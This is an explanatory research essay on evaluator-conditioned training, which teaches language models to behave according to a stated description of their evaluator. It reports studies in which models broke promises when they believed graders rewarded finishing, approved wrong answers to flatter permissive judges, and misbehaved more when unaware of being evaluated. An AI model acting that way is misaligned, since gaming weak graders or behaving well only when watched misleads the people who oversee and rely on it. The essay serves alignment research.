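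A model can also learn to ignore its prompt. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained language models to answer whether a conversation involved a particular harm. When they then asked a model whether the user in similar conversations was French, it kept answering yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered this question correctly before training. They call this "sticking".

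ECT creates similar conditions, since the tasks stay the same and only the label changes. But the model that got stuck had seen only one question in training and never needed to read it, whereas ECT varies the label and rewards the model for using it. Martin and Roger largely fixed the problem by training the model on general instructions afterwards, with only a small loss on the original task. The same remedy could work for ECT, provided the model still responds to the label afterwards.

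### A model that doubts the description

No perfect evaluator exists, so a model given a label for one might interpret the label correctly but treat it as false, and behave as it would for the evaluators from training. The forum post calls this "rolling to disbelieve".

In reply, the researchers distinguish two ways a model could use a label. It could use the label to look up a real evaluation procedure it already knows about, which would fail if the label described an imaginary procedure. Or it could treat the label as information in its own right. They argue that training encourages the second use, because the labels in training are true and give the model information about its reward that it couldn't otherwise have. They expect a model to rely more on the label's content when the lookup fails, but they remain uncertain and say the problem deserves more attention.

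Evidence from 2026 supports both the idea and the worry. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

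A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward finishing, and 9% when it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the evaluator can therefore strongly affect behaviour, as ECT requires, and in this case the effect grew with training.

But Højmark and colleagues taught these beliefs through fine-tuning because they expected the model to disbelieve implausible claims in its prompt, or to treat them as a test. An ECT label is also a claim in the prompt. In one of their examples, a model asked for an odd number gave an even one because a stray note in the prompt said that a grader rewarded even numbers. In another, a model identified a stated grader preference as a trap and did the opposite.

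An extreme label may be less believable than a moderate one. In the inoculation experiments with realistic reward hacks, telling the model that only dangerously misaligned AIs would behave this way seemed to reduce misalignment slightly, when it should have increased it. The post suggests that the model took the prompt less seriously because it was so exaggerated. For use after training, Harris proposes a fairly believable label that asks the model to follow its constitution (the developer's written principles) as judged by a team of alignment researchers. A claim that infallible judges will spend a year on every answer would be harder to believe.

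More capable models may also form their own view of who is judging them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that during one part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about how its answers would be scored, sometimes incorrectly. A model that looks for clues about who is judging it could find some that contradict the label. Neither ECT experiment tests this, because both use small models on short tasks with nothing to investigate.

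### Better exploitation of weak evaluators

One reader of the forum post objected that ECT could make a model better at exploiting weak evaluators as well as better behaved under strong ones. Nobody in the discussion answered this. The objection holds in the flattery experiment, where the reward table makes approving wrong answers the best policy whenever the label is above 67%. When the researchers varied the label, wrong approvals rose as the described evaluator became more permissive.

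The best reply is that ECT is meant to attach exploits to descriptions of weak evaluators, and the developer never uses those descriptions after training. The clean split in *Countdown-Code* suggests this can work. Unlabelled training on the same feedback may produce the exploits without attaching them to any such description, and the unlabelled models in the addition task did approve nearly all wrong answers.

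This reply assumes that the strict label is always present and that the model believes it. Højmark and colleagues call behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what a model believes its grader rewards, and ECT trains this dependence on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that if a model behaves well because it believes someone is monitoring it, the good behaviour may stop wherever it believes no one is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated, and decreased when they added it.

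An ECT model might misbehave if a document in its input described a careless evaluator, or if the context suggested that nobody would check its work. Researchers could test for this by giving ECT models and models trained without labels the same tasks with a weak label, a strict label, no label, and a strict label that other clues contradict.

### A test with the strongest evaluators held out

A more decisive experiment would need a task in which better evaluators reward better behaviour all the way up the scale. A small change to the addition task would be enough. Suppose it had three kinds of problem, and flattery earned s on the first, 1.5s on the second and 3s on the third. Honesty would then earn more when s is below 1, 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. On the third kind, flattery would earn more at every label used in training. A model that became honest on those problems at 0% would be extending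 the pattern from the other two kinds, even though training had always discouraged honesty on the third.

The forum post plans a more realistic test, in which language models of different sizes, or with different amounts of time to think, judge computer programs. With five judges, for example, the weakest might detect only crashes, and each stronger one would also detect a further kind of fault, ending with security holes. The researchers would train on feedback from the three weakest judges, labelled with a description of each. The two strongest would form a held-out top band of supervisors rather than of outputs. The researchers would then ask for programs that would satisfy the fifth judge, and count the faults with hidden tests.

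To interpret the result, the researchers would need several comparisons:

- the same ECT model asked to satisfy the third judge, the best one in its training;
- a model trained without labels on feedback from the third judge alone;
- a model trained without labels on feedback from all three judges;
- the ECT model with a new label that has nothing to do with judging;
- the original model with a description of the fifth judge;
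- a model trained directly on the fifth judge's feedback.

The first two comparisons matter most. If ECT beat only the model trained on all three judges, the labels might only have helped it separate good feedback from bad, as return labels do for Decision Transformer. The result would count as extrapolation only if asking for the fifth judge gave fewer faults than both asking for the third and training on the third alone. The irrelevant label and the original model would show how much of any gain came from pretraining. The last comparison would show how much of the possible improvement ECT had achieved, as the ceiling does in weak-to-strong experiments.

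The researchers should also choose settings and saved versions using only the first three judges. Their results would need to be far more consistent between runs. If they varied as much as in the flattery experiment, the researchers would need more than 150 runs of each kind to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

Labels based on a judge's measured error rate would be easier to extrapolate than labels based on its size, because a model with twice as many parameters may not detect any more faults. The researchers could check whether the larger judges are more accurate by measuring the error rates of all five before training.

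Even this experiment requires someone to pretend not to have the fifth judge. The researchers acknowledge in their forum post that nobody can demonstrate behaviour that no available evaluator can assess, because doing so would require the evaluator that ECT assumes is missing.
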